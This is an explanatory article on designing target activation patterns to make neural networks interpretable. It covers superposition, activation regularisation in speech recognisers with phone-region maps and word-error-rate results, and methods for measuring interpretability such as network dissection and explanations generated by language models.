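# Target activation patterns and the interpretability of deep networks

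## What is a target activation pattern, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A target activation pattern is a pattern that a designer chooses for the activity inside an artificial neural network and uses training to encourage. It may be a map on which each speech sound has its own region, a limit on how many internal units respond at once, or a list of named concepts with one unit for each. The main purpose is to make the network easier to interpret. An ordinarily trained network can recognise speech or continue a text very well while its internal activity makes little sense to the people who built it. Some engineers also use target patterns to counter over-fitting, which occurs when a network matches its training examples closely but does worse on new ones.

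### What happens in a hidden layer

The simplest kind of network turns an input into an output in stages, called layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and so is the output, for instance a probability for each possible answer. The layers in between are hidden layers, and they consist of units, which researchers also call nodes or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its own weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. What comes out is the unit's activation for that input. For a whole layer,

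h = φ(Wh′ + b),

where h′ holds the activations of the layer before, W the weights, b the biases, and φ is the non-linear function. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Training chooses the weights and biases to reduce a loss L, which measures how wrong the outputs are over a set of examples. For a classifier, L is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The back-propagation algorithm calculates how L would change if each weight changed slightly, and training repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers L. L depends on the hidden activations only through the output, so two networks with identical outputs have the same loss, even if the hidden activations of one are much easier to interpret.

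### Why a trained layer is hard to read

*Improving Interpretability and Regularisation in Deep Learning* (Wu, Gales and colleagues, 2018), a paper on speech recognition, begins with the most basic difficulty, which is that hidden units come in no particular order. If unit 3 and unit 700 are swapped, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network computes exactly the same function. A unit's position therefore carries no information, and a picture of the layer gives no insight. The lack of order also makes units hard to handle in groups. That matters when, for example, engineers want to adapt a recogniser to a new speaker but have too few recordings to estimate a separate adjustment for every unit.

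The arbitrary order of units would matter little if each unit stood for one thing, because someone could go through the layer and label them. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation, in which one computing element represents each entity. They argued instead for a distributed representation, in which many units together represent each entity and each unit helps represent many entities, on grounds of efficiency and generalisation. For example, if the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, changing the weights to record that chimpanzees like onions also changes what the network computes about gorillas, without any extra mechanism.

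"Distributed" covers two different things, however, and only one of them is bad news for a reader. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, separates them with an old example of coloured shapes. In one code there is a neuron for green and a neuron for square, and both fire for a green square. Olah calls this composition, and it is easy to read, because each neuron keeps its meaning whatever the others do. In the other code four on/off neurons number up to sixteen coloured shapes, the way four binary digits number sixteen items. No neuron in it means a colour or a shape. Olah regards this dense code as an extreme case of superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "green" or "text in French".)

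In real networks, the problem appears as polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. They think the simpler explanation is that the network has grouped unrelated things together, though they grant that a paw and the front of a car might share some deep property that people fail to see. Such neurons are common. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, on the forum LessWrong, collects earlier observations, including a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

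There is often no reason to expect a single neuron to mean something. Sometimes a list of numbers has only linear operations around it, as with word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. Multiplying these vectors by any invertible matrix M and the next weights by M⁻¹ leaves the model's outputs the same but can completely change the coordinates, so no coordinate is special.

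An elementwise non-linearity, which acts on each unit's number separately, removes this freedom. For example, ReLU turns a layer's sums of (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the sums by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Because the rotation changes the function, the axes along which ReLU acts are a fact about the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. The order of the units is still arbitrary, because swapping two units before ReLU and swapping them back afterwards gives the same result. A privileged basis makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

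### Three colours in two neurons

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, have an example small enough to check by hand. There are three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, and only two neurons to hold them. One option is to give red the first neuron and blue the second, and to lose green altogether. The other is to give each colour a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

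- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

The layer stores a mixture as the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by the amount of its colour. (Activations in this example can be negative.) The first neuron responds to all three colours and the second to green and blue, so both are polysemantic, although each colour still has its own direction.

The drawback is that different mixtures can land on the same point, because equal amounts of all three colours cancel out. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0), and white lands on the same point as black. This ambiguity disappears if at most two colours are ever present at once. The only way to change a mixture without moving its point is to add or subtract equal amounts of all three colours. Adding would make all three colours present, and subtracting would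 make at least one amount negative.

We read the colours back by taking the inner product of the stored point with each direction and applying ReLU. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so red is recovered exactly. Red and green together give 1/2 for each of them and −1 for the third colour, so after ReLU the correct pair is recovered at half strength. Researchers call this distortion interference.

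Networks learn arrangements like this without being explicitly trained to. In one experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The number stored depends on a tradeoff between the benefit of another feature and the harm of interference. Rare features seldom occur together, so they interfere less, and ReLU filters out much of the interference that remains. A version of the network without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

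The experimenters themselves thought it very unclear what to generalise from this to large networks. The idea that superposition accounts for most polysemantic neurons is still a hypothesis, though a well-motivated one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the practical consequence that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. A designer who can give only some features their own neuron would presumably start with the frequent or safety-critical ones.

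### Adding a pattern to the loss

Since the ordinary loss is indifferent to legibility, the obvious remedy is to put legibility into the loss. Wu and colleagues call the chosen form a target pattern and the method activation regularisation. Training then minimises

F(θ) = L(θ) + ηR(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights and biases, L is the task loss, R measures the mismatch between the activations and the target pattern, averaged over the training examples, and the number η sets how much the mismatch counts. With η at zero this is ordinary training. The mismatch can be a squared distance or any other measure that back-propagation can handle. The target may even be zero everywhere, in which case the penalty simply discourages large activations.

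Suppose, in the colour example, a designer wants the first neuron to stand for red and the second for green, with neither responding to blue. The targets are (1, 0) for pure red, (0, 1) for pure green and (0, 0) for pure blue. For the three directions above, the squared mismatch is 0 for red, about 0.27 for green and 1 for blue, so R is about 0.42. To bring R to zero, training has to rotate green onto the second axis and reduce blue to zero. If the task depends on blue, this raises L, and η sets the balance between L and R. A third neuron would remove the conflict, so a readable pattern can require either lower accuracy or a larger network.

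### Kinds of pattern

Designers differ first in what they specify. Some specify a layout, meaning where activity occurs. Wu and colleagues, for example, arrange the 1,024 units of a layer in a 32 × 32 grid and can then specify that neighbouring units behave alike. Others specify how many units are active. The TopK rule keeps the K largest activations of a layer and sets the rest to zero, but it does not specify what any unit responds to. (Sparse activation in this sense differs from sparse features, which seldom occur in the data.) The most specific targets give a unit or region a named meaning, tying it to a concept that people already have.

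A target pattern that assigns named meanings to parts of the network needs labels. For example, penalising activity outside the region for the vowel "aa" requires labels that mark when somebody is saying "aa". Smoothness over a grid and limits on the number of active units need no labels, because the same constraint applies to every input. Labels can put into the network only concepts that somebody thought of beforehand. A pattern without labels lets the network form its own features, but a person must still find out afterwards what they are.

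A penalty enforces the pattern only softly, because training may leave some mismatch if that lowers the task loss enough. An activation function can build the pattern in, so that it holds on every input and there is no η to tune. A bottleneck layer lets the input affect the prediction only through units that training has matched to labelled concepts.

| Approach | What the designer specifies | Labels | Enforcement |
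|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-sound regions (Wu and colleagues) | layout and named meaning | yes | penalty |
| Smooth grid (Wu and colleagues) | layout | no | penalty |
| TopK | number of active units | no | activation function |
| Softmax linear units (Elhage and colleagues) | a few strong units, approximately | no | activation function |
| Concept bottleneck | named meaning | yes | bottleneck layer |

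The table covers only some of the ways to make a model interpretable by design. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of language models meant to be interpretable in this way, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish five design principles. Concept bottlenecks fall under "concept alignment", and limits on activity fall under "latent sparsity induction". Under the other three, the designer shapes the computation rather than the pattern of activations, for example by using transparent mathematical building blocks or separate modules.

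### Reading a network after training

The rival strategy doesn't change training and instead analyses the trained network. Its best-known tool for this problem is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a layer. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature, as the three colour directions do in the plane. Because the sum is only approximate, part of the original activity remains unexplained.

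That error is one reason to want the readable units inside the network itself. Gao and colleagues count a method as intrinsic only if its interpretable parts are part of the network's computation, so that changing them changes the output. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues add a practical reason, the intuition that superposition should be easier to avoid during training than to undo later. But analyzing a network after training doesn't reduce its accuracy, and it works on models that someone else has trained.

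### Two claims to test

Anyone who proposes a target pattern makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that, after training, the activations on new inputs have the intended form. This is fairly easy to check by computing R on inputs not used in training or by plotting the layer's activations.

The other claim, that the pattern's appearance helps someone understand the network, doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a network stores red as (1, 0), green as (0, 1) and blue as (−1, 0). It meets the requirement that no more than one neuron be non-zero for a pure colour, yet the first neuron stands for both red and blue. Gao and colleagues note that sparsity doesn't guarantee clear meaning in language models either, because features may remain polysemantic. Hinton and colleagues warned in 1986 that people who set every connection of a network by hand find it easier to believe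 that they understand its behaviour, but that "this understanding can often be illusory" if that behaviour really comes from many units influencing one another.

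## How were target patterns built into speech recognisers, and what did they change?

The phrase "target pattern" comes from speech recognition, where a small group of researchers in Singapore and Cambridge developed the idea between 2015 and 2018. Speech suits the idea well because a language has only a few dozen phones, or speech sounds, and researchers can label nearly every moment of a training recording with the phone being spoken. The phones gave the group a ready-made list of meanings to assign to parts of a network.

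A recogniser of that period cut a recording into short slices called frames and turned each frame into a list of acoustic measurements. A network then took nine neighbouring frames at a time (468 numbers in the English experiments) and gave a probability to each of several thousand states. Each state was a portion of a phone spoken between two particular other phones. The networks were plain feed-forward networks with five hidden layers, usually of 1,024 units each. A hidden Markov model, which describes how states follow one another, and a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, turned the probabilities into text. Researchers judged a recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, as a percentage of the words spoken.

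### From stimulated learning to activation regularisation

In *Improving the interpretability of deep neural networks with stimulated learning*, Tan, Sim and Gales (2015) wanted to understand how hidden layers respond to different inputs and to use that knowledge to change the model's behaviour. They arranged each layer's units in a two-dimensional grid and added constraints during training so that each phone would activate its own region. The regions appeared, and the network classified no worse.

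In 2016 Wu, Karanasou and colleagues, in *Stimulated Deep Neural Network for Speech Recognition*, applied the method to large-vocabulary recognisers, aiming to reduce errors and make adaptation to new speakers easier. Ragni, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Stimulated Training for Automatic Speech Recognition and Keyword Search in Limited Resource Conditions*, tried it on eight languages with little training data. In 2018 Wu and colleagues generalised the method under the name activation regularisation, with phone regions as one pattern among several. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Structured Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2018), gives the longest account. Interpretability was the main aim in 2015, but by 2018 nearly all the tables were about recognition errors.

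### The four steps

Wu and colleagues construct R, the mismatch penalty that η multiplies in the training loss, in four steps.

They first scale the 32 × 32 grid of units to fit a square with sides of length 1, which gives each unit i a position sᵢ. These positions don't affect what the network computes and are used only in the penalty.

Next they transform the activations, because the raw numbers can mislead. A unit may have a high activation on every input and still do almost nothing, if its weights into the next layer are tiny. They therefore multiply each activation hᵢ by the overall size of the unit's outgoing weights:

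aᵢ = βᵢhᵢ, with βᵢ = √(Σₖ wᵢₖ²),

where wᵢₖ is the weight from unit i to unit k of the next layer. Dividing by the total for the layer then gives

pᵢ = aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ,

a set of values that add up to one, like probabilities. This works only if no activation is negative. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any sum z into the range from 0 to 1, meets that condition.

Another transformation, high-pass filtering, keeps abrupt changes in activation from one unit to the next and removes gradual ones. In the experiments, it subtracted the average activation of the eight surrounding units from each unit's activation, using a 3 × 3 filter with 1 in the centre and −0.125 everywhere else. Xiong and colleagues had used such a filter in a conversational speech recogniser in 2016.

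The third step is to set the target. For phone regions, each of 46 English phones needs a position on the grid. Wu and colleagues average the acoustic measurements over all the frames of each phone and pass the 46 averages to t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions that tries to keep similar items close together. On the example map in Ragni and colleagues, vowels occupy roughly the bottom half and consonants the top. The target for a frame is then a Gaussian bump, a smooth hill centred on the position sₚ of the phone in that frame:

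gᵢ = exp(−‖sᵢ − sₚ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖sⱼ − sₚ‖² / 2σ²).

The number σ sets the width of the hill. An older kind of recogniser uses the training recordings and their transcripts to label each frame with its phone. The pattern uses these labels only in the training penalty. After training, the network receives only sound.

The other target is zero for every unit on every frame. Pushing the layer's high-pass-filtered activity towards zero encourages each unit to match the average of its neighbours, so activity varies smoothly across the layer.

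Finally, a formula measures the mismatch D between the transformed activations and the target. The simplest choice is the squared difference, added up over the units. It works well if both sets of numbers have a similar range, but ReLU activations have no upper limit, and scaling the target to suit them takes a lot of trial and error. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σᵢ gᵢ log(gᵢ / pᵢ),

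avoids the problem by comparing two distributions, at the price of excluding functions with negative outputs. (A function with a known lower limit can get round this. For tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, adding 1 is enough.) The negative cosine similarity looks only at the angle between the two lists of numbers and ignores their size, so it suits any activation function.

R is the average of D over the training frames, summed over the hidden layers. The experiments compare three combinations:

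| Name | Transformation | Target | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | outgoing weights, then division by the total | phone regions | KL divergence |
| Cos | outgoing weights | phone regions | negative cosine |
| Smooth | high-pass filter | zero | squared error |

### Three units and one phone

For example, suppose a layer has three units in a row at positions 0, 0.5 and 1, the phone is at 0, and σ² is 0.1, the value in most of the experiments. The units' squared distances from the phone are 0, 0.25 and 1. Dividing these by 2σ² = 0.2 gives 0, 1.25 and 5, and exponentiating their negatives gives 1, 0.287 and 0.007. Dividing these by their sum gives a target of about (0.77, 0.22, 0.005).

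Suppose that on some frame of this phone the activations are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, and the sizes of the outgoing weights are 2, 1 and 0.2. Multiplying each activation by its weight size gives 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and dividing by the total gives shares of (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). The third unit is more active than the second but has a smaller share because its outgoing weights are smaller. These shares are close to the target, with a KL divergence of only about 0.05 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The divergence would be about 0.54 if all three units had equal shares, and about 2.2 if the shares were in reverse order, (0.05, 0.15, 0.8).

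The derivative with respect to aᵢ is (1 − gᵢ/pᵢ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, so training pushes a unit up if its share is below its target and down if its share is above it. In the example, the first unit barely changes, the second goes up, and the third goes down most strongly.

The cosine measure ranks these cases in the same order. The cosine with the target is about 0.99 for (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and 0.72 for equal shares. Doubling every activation would not change either value.

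The Smooth pattern, by contrast, heavily penalises a single unit at 1 among neighbours at 0, but it penalises a large patch of units all at 1 only along the patch's border. A layer in which every unit had the same activation would satisfy the pattern perfectly and be useless, so the ordinary loss has to keep the units different.

### Word error rates

The first experiments in the 2018 paper used 15 hours of speech from 84 speakers, read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. The test sets are small, with a little under an hour of speech in each. For networks with sigmoid units, Wu and colleagues report these word error rates, in per cent:

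| Training | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Dropout | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| KL | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Cos | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| Smooth | 9.8 | 10.1 |

The best result on the development set was a drop from 10.0 to 9.7, or three fewer errors per thousand words. Networks with ReLU or tanh units usually improved by similar amounts. With Cos, for example, the ReLU network went from 10.9 to 10.5 on the development set, but only from 10.9 to 10.8 on the evaluation set. The ReLU and tanh networks all made more errors than the sigmoid ones.

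The most informative comparison in the table is with dropout, a standard remedy for over-fitting that randomly switches off units during training and is unrelated to interpretability. Wu and colleagues write that their patterns did slightly better than dropout on the evaluation set and about equally well on the development set, but their numbers show the reverse. The patterns did better on the development set, which the experimenters had used to choose η and σ. On the evaluation set, KL tied with dropout, and Cos and Smooth were a tenth of a point worse. Wu describes the comparison correctly in the thesis. These results give little reason to think that a target pattern prevents errors on this task any better than an ordinary method does.

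The results on broadcast news are more impressive. The training data was 144 hours of speech from about 8,000 speakers. KL cut the ordinary network's error rate from 12.5% to 11.9% on the development set (Dev03) and from 10.7% to 10.3% on the evaluation set (Eval03). Cos reached 12.3% and 10.6%. Smooth reached 12.2% on Dev03 but didn't improve on the ordinary network's 10.7% on Eval03. Recognisers of the time usually went through another stage of training, which aimed to reduce phone errors over whole utterances. KL kept some of its gain after this stage, with error rates of 11.2% against 11.6% on Dev03 and 9.8% against 10.1% on Eval03.

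The size of such gains depends on the baseline, which differed between publications. The ordinary network scored 12.7% on Dev03 in the 2016 paper and 12.5% in the 2018 one, while the phone-region network scored 11.9% in both. For the ordinary network after the second stage of training, the thesis reports 11.4% rather than 11.6%, which halves the gain on that set to 0.2 points.

The widest test covered eight languages from Babel, an American government research programme on speech recognition and search in languages with few resources. Each language had 40 hours of telephone conversation for training but no pronunciation dictionary, so Ragni and colleagues put graphemes (written characters) on the grid instead of phones. The recogniser combined four acoustic models, only two of which used the KL pattern. Ragni and colleagues also measured how well it could find about 2,000 keywords in the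 recordings. The keyword score is 1 for a perfect search and falls with the rate of missed keywords and, about a thousand times as steeply, with the rate of false alarms.

| Language | Word error rate, ordinary | Word error rate, KL | Keyword score, ordinary | Keyword score, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pashto | 44.6 | 44.4 | 0.464 | 0.467 |
| Guarani | 45.2 | 44.9 | 0.580 | 0.587 |
| Igbo | 55.3 | 55.1 | 0.397 | 0.399 |
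| Amharic | 41.1 | 40.8 | 0.640 | 0.652 |
| Mongolian | 47.8 | 47.6 | 0.532 | 0.543 |
| Javanese | 50.9 | 50.7 | 0.492 | 0.499 |
| Dholuo | 38.5 | 38.3 | 0.643 | 0.645 |
| Georgian | 39.4 | 38.9 | 0.718 | 0.727 |

The pattern improved results in all eight languages, which is unlikely to be chance, especially as the languages come from eight different families. The gains are small, though, and they shrink as the rest of the recogniser improves. In Javanese, KL improved a single network from 58.2% to 57.2%, but the gain fell to 0.7 points after the second stage of training and to 0.2 in the full combination.

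Enlarging the grid to 45 × 45 units per layer lowered the error further, from 47.6% to 46.8% for Mongolian and from 44.4% to 43.8% for Pashto, though an even larger 55 × 55 grid made little difference for Igbo. Ragni and colleagues took this as a sign that the method scales. But they didn't train an ordinary network of the larger size, so the improvement could come simply from having twice as many units.

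### How strong the pattern should be

A penalty that helps at one strength can do harm at another. On the *Wall Street Journal* development set, with σ² at 0.1, Wu and colleagues found the following for KL, where the ordinary network had 10.0%:

| η | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 10.6 |

They also measured both parts of the loss on held-out data. As η rose, the KL divergence kept falling, so the activations moved closer to the phone map, while the cross-entropy fell at first and then rose. A small η therefore reduced over-fitting, but a large one used up capacity that the network needed for recognising speech. The harm at η = 0.5 was twice as large as the best gain.

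The useful range of strengths also differs between tasks. The best strength tried was 0.2 for the *Wall Street Journal* and 0.05 for broadcast news. On broadcast news, the network scored 12.6% at 0.2, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 12.5%. Wu nevertheless writes in the thesis that every strength from 0.05 to 0.2 beat the baseline. The same sentence appears in the 2016 paper, where it was true because the baseline was 12.7%.

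Wu's thesis includes one attempt to build the pattern into the architecture instead of using a penalty. In Wu's deep activation mixture model, a hidden layer's output is the sum of a smooth surface, made from 48 Gaussian hills that each stand for a phone, and a residual that adjusts each unit separately. With the hills fixed, the network had error rates of 9.8% and 10.1% on the two *Wall Street Journal* sets, close to those of the KL network. When training could move the hills, many drifted far outside the grid, where they hardly affected the layer, and the error rates rose to 10.1% and 10.2%. Training with the ordinary loss therefore did not preserve the pattern, even though the architecture included it.

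It is less clear how much the content of the pattern matters. Smooth uses no phone labels, yet it came within a tenth of a point of KL on the *Wall Street Journal*. In Pashto, Ragni and colleagues compared grids with 37 plain graphemes, with 107 that also recorded position in the word, and with 137 that added details such as diacritics. All three gave 48.0% or 48.1%, against 48.4% for ordinary training. On broadcast news and in Javanese, KL did clearly better than Smooth. But it also did better than Cos, which has the same phone map, so the way of measuring the mismatch may explain as much as the labels do. Neither Ragni and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tried a grid with the phones at random positions, which would have helped to show whether a sensible map makes a difference.

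### What the regions explain

The 2018 paper's main evidence for interpretability is a figure with four panels, one for each kind of training, each showing the third hidden layer on a single frame of the vowel "aa". In the ordinary network, the bright spots are scattered across the grid. In the KL and Cos networks, they cluster around the position of "aa", while the Smooth network has a gently varying surface with no particular centre. The 2016 paper and the thesis have similar pictures for a frame of "ay". Together with the falling KL divergence on held-out data, the pictures are good evidence that the network learns the pattern it was trained to adopt. But they are circular as evidence of interpretability, because the penalty rewarded exactly this appearance.

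Anyone with the phone map can guess the phone from the KL network's picture, which nobody could do with the ordinary network. But the recogniser's output already identifies the phone, usually more precisely. An engineer would want the inside of the network to show something the output doesn't, such as which acoustic cue made it confuse two vowels, or what the second layer does differently from the fourth. The map gives little help with that second question, because the penalty pushes all five layers towards the same picture.

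The regions are also wide. With σ² at 0.1, about 322 of the 1,024 units lie within one standard deviation of a phone's position, unless that position is too near an edge. If the 46 phones were spread evenly over the grid, a typical unit would be that close to about eleven of them. A single unit's position therefore still indicates at best a family of similar sounds rather than one phone, and the unit may also respond to many things that the labels don't cover, such as the speaker's voice or background noise. Wu and colleagues mention that noise types or speaker variations could have their own regions, but their experiments use only phones and graphemes.

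Speaker adaptation provides stronger evidence that the layout is useful. The technique, called learning hidden unit contributions, multiplies each unit's activation by a factor learned for the current speaker. A network with five layers of 1,024 units has 5,120 of these factors, and in a 2016 experiment Wu and colleagues estimated them all from a single utterance, about ten seconds long on average. They used the recogniser's own first attempt at a transcript, as no correct one was available.

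If neighbouring units behave alike, they can share what little information there is. Wu and colleagues therefore added a penalty on differences between the adapted outputs of nearby units. In slightly simplified notation it is

½ Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ (βᵢαᵢhᵢ − βⱼαⱼhⱼ)²,

averaged over the frames of the utterance and summed over the layers. Here αᵢ is the speaker's factor for unit i, and qᵢⱼ is a weight that shrinks as the distance between units i and j grows. It fades quickly, with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about three units on the grid. The word error rates on broadcast news, in per cent, were:

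| Network | Adaptation | Dev03 | Eval03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Ordinary | separate factors | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary | smoothed over neighbours | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| Phone regions | none | 11.9 | 10.3 |
| Phone regions | separate factors | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| Phone regions | smoothed over neighbours | 11.4 | 9.9 |

The ordinary network serves as a control. Its units are in arbitrary order, and smoothing across neighbouring units cancelled the benefit of adaptation. In the network with phone regions, the same smoothing helped by 0.2 points on one set and 0.1 on the other. Unlike in the ordinary network, then, a unit's position carries information that engineers can use to adapt to new speakers. The additional gain is small, and the experimenters chose the strength of the smoothing on Dev03. Because the gain depends only on neighbouring units being alike, the Smooth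 pattern might do just as well without any phone labels, but the adaptation experiments used only the KL version.

None of this shows that the network uses the region for "aa" to recognise "aa". Activity there could satisfy the penalty while the network relied on fainter activity elsewhere to recognise the sound. Weighting activity by outgoing weights makes this less likely, because a unit with no influence on the next layer doesn't count towards the pattern, but the influences of different units can still cancel out in later layers.

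Tan and colleagues had tested this directly in 2015 by suppressing the activations in one region at a time. Accuracy fell more for the corresponding phone than for the others. The map thus correctly predicted the effect of interfering with the network, which is a different kind of evidence from a picture. The experiment is also the closest this line of work came to its original aim of using knowledge of a model's hidden layers to change its behaviour. The result is comparative, so accuracy may have fallen for other phones too, and one would expect it to where regions overlap as much as they do at σ² = 0.1. The papers of 2016, 2017 and 2018 don't repeat the experiment, so nobody has shown that switching off a region in the recognisers with lower error rates reduces accuracy most for the corresponding phone.

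## How can one tell whether a network has become easier to understand?

The 2015 suppression experiment involved changing the network and observing the effects, but most evidence about interpretability is only descriptive. Researchers record a network's activations on many inputs and assess how well they match ideas that people already have. They may rely on a viewer, a formula, a panel of raters or another network for this assessment, and each method misses something.

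### Looking at the activations

The simplest method is to plot a layer's activations for many inputs, keeping the units in the same arrangement, and look for order across the pictures. A single orderly picture is not enough, because the order of the units is arbitrary. Anyone can take an ordinary speech recogniser, sort its units by their activation on one frame of "aa", and place them on a grid so that the picture shows a smooth hill.

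Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that any picture of a network's inside is already an interpretation, because somebody has to reduce hundreds of dimensions to two or three. Images optimised to activate a neuron strongly tend to look like noise until researchers restrict the search to natural-looking images, so part of the meaning a viewer finds in the result comes from the restriction. Offert suggests showing many images instead of one.

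### Overlap with labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured interpretability numerically instead of relying on a viewer's impression. Their method applies to convolutional networks, in which each unit computes its activation at every position in an image, producing a small map. They assembled images labelled for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, with most labels assigned pixel by pixel.

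For each unit k, they find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. They enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image x and mark every pixel that reaches the threshold. The marked area is the mask Mₖ(x). If L_c(x) is the area that carries the label c, the score is the intersection over union,

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

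where the bars mean the number of pixels. It is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, and it takes the label with the highest score. The result for a whole layer is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

The cut-off is so low that a unit can count as a lamp detector even when 92% of its mask lies outside the lamps. Suppose the mask covers 10,000 pixels, lamps cover another 10,000, and the two areas share 770. The union has 19,230 pixels, so the score is just over 0.04 and the unit qualifies. But a much higher cut-off would wrongly exclude a unit that fires only on lamps but whose mask covers a tenth of the lamp area, because its score is just 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

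To check the labels, raters looked at 15 highlighted images for each unit and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes, they accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method's main limitation is that a unit gets a low score, however clear its meaning, if it responds to a concept missing from the labelled collection.

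One experiment shows that the score measures something the loss does not. Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 activations of that last layer by a random rotation matrix. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's answers need not change, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

### Asking people

Text has no outlines to compare with, so Elhage and colleagues used human raters to test softmax linear units, an activation function that lets the large values in a layer suppress the small ones. The raters, some of the researchers, typically saw 20 passages on which a neuron fired strongly, shaded darker where activation was higher. They had one or two minutes to look for a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music". If the rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings, they marked the neuron as interpretable. At each of five network sizes, they rated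 60 neurons from a network with softmax linear units and 60 from an ordinary one, in random order and without knowing which network a neuron came from.

Blinding prevents raters from favouring their own invention, but it doesn't give them a common standard. Two of the raters accepted about 40% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the new ones. The third, who was less willing to ignore weak firings, accepted about 20% and 60%, which doubles the apparent effect. With 60 neurons per network, chance also gives the difference between two such percentages a standard error of about nine points.

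The raters also saw no negative examples, meaning passages that fit the rule but don't activate the neuron, unless one happened to be next to a positive example. They could therefore mistake a neuron that fires only on opera reviews for one that fires on music in general.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a more demanding version in *Towards Monosemanticity* to compare sparse autoencoder features with ordinary neurons. One blinded rater scored each explanation for confidence, specificity, and fit with both the unit's activations and the words it made more likely. They wrote that they trusted no measure more than human judgement, but it is slow, and the rater scored only 162 features and neurons in total.

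### Asking a language model

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to explain neurons and score the explanations. A language model first reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A model given only this explanation then predicts the neuron's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word) in other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

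The method could cover all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2, but the score depends on both the neuron and the explainer. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that more capable explainer models got higher average scores, and that GPT-4 still gave worse explanations than people did. Scores from studies that use different explainers therefore can't be compared directly.

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation, so later studies mostly use tests that need less. In detection, which the research group EleutherAI describes, the model reads the explanation and picks out the passages that activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are highlighted, and the model judges whether the highlighting matches the unit's real activity. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) uses a typical set-up.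 The explainer received 40 passages, four from each of ten bands of activation strength. The scorer then judged 50 passages that activated the unit, five from each band, and 50 that did not activate it.

If half the passages are active, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Suppose an explanation fits a fraction r of the active passages and none of the inactive ones. A scorer that applies the explanation perfectly then reaches an accuracy of (1 + r)/2, so an accuracy of 0.8 can mean that the explanation fails for 40% of the active passages.

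Random silent passages also make the test too easy. Consider a neuron that fires on "bank" only when the word refers to a river. The explanation "the word bank" could get a nearly perfect score, because few random passages contain the word in either sense. To expose the mistake, the test would need near misses, such as passages that use "bank" in the financial sense.

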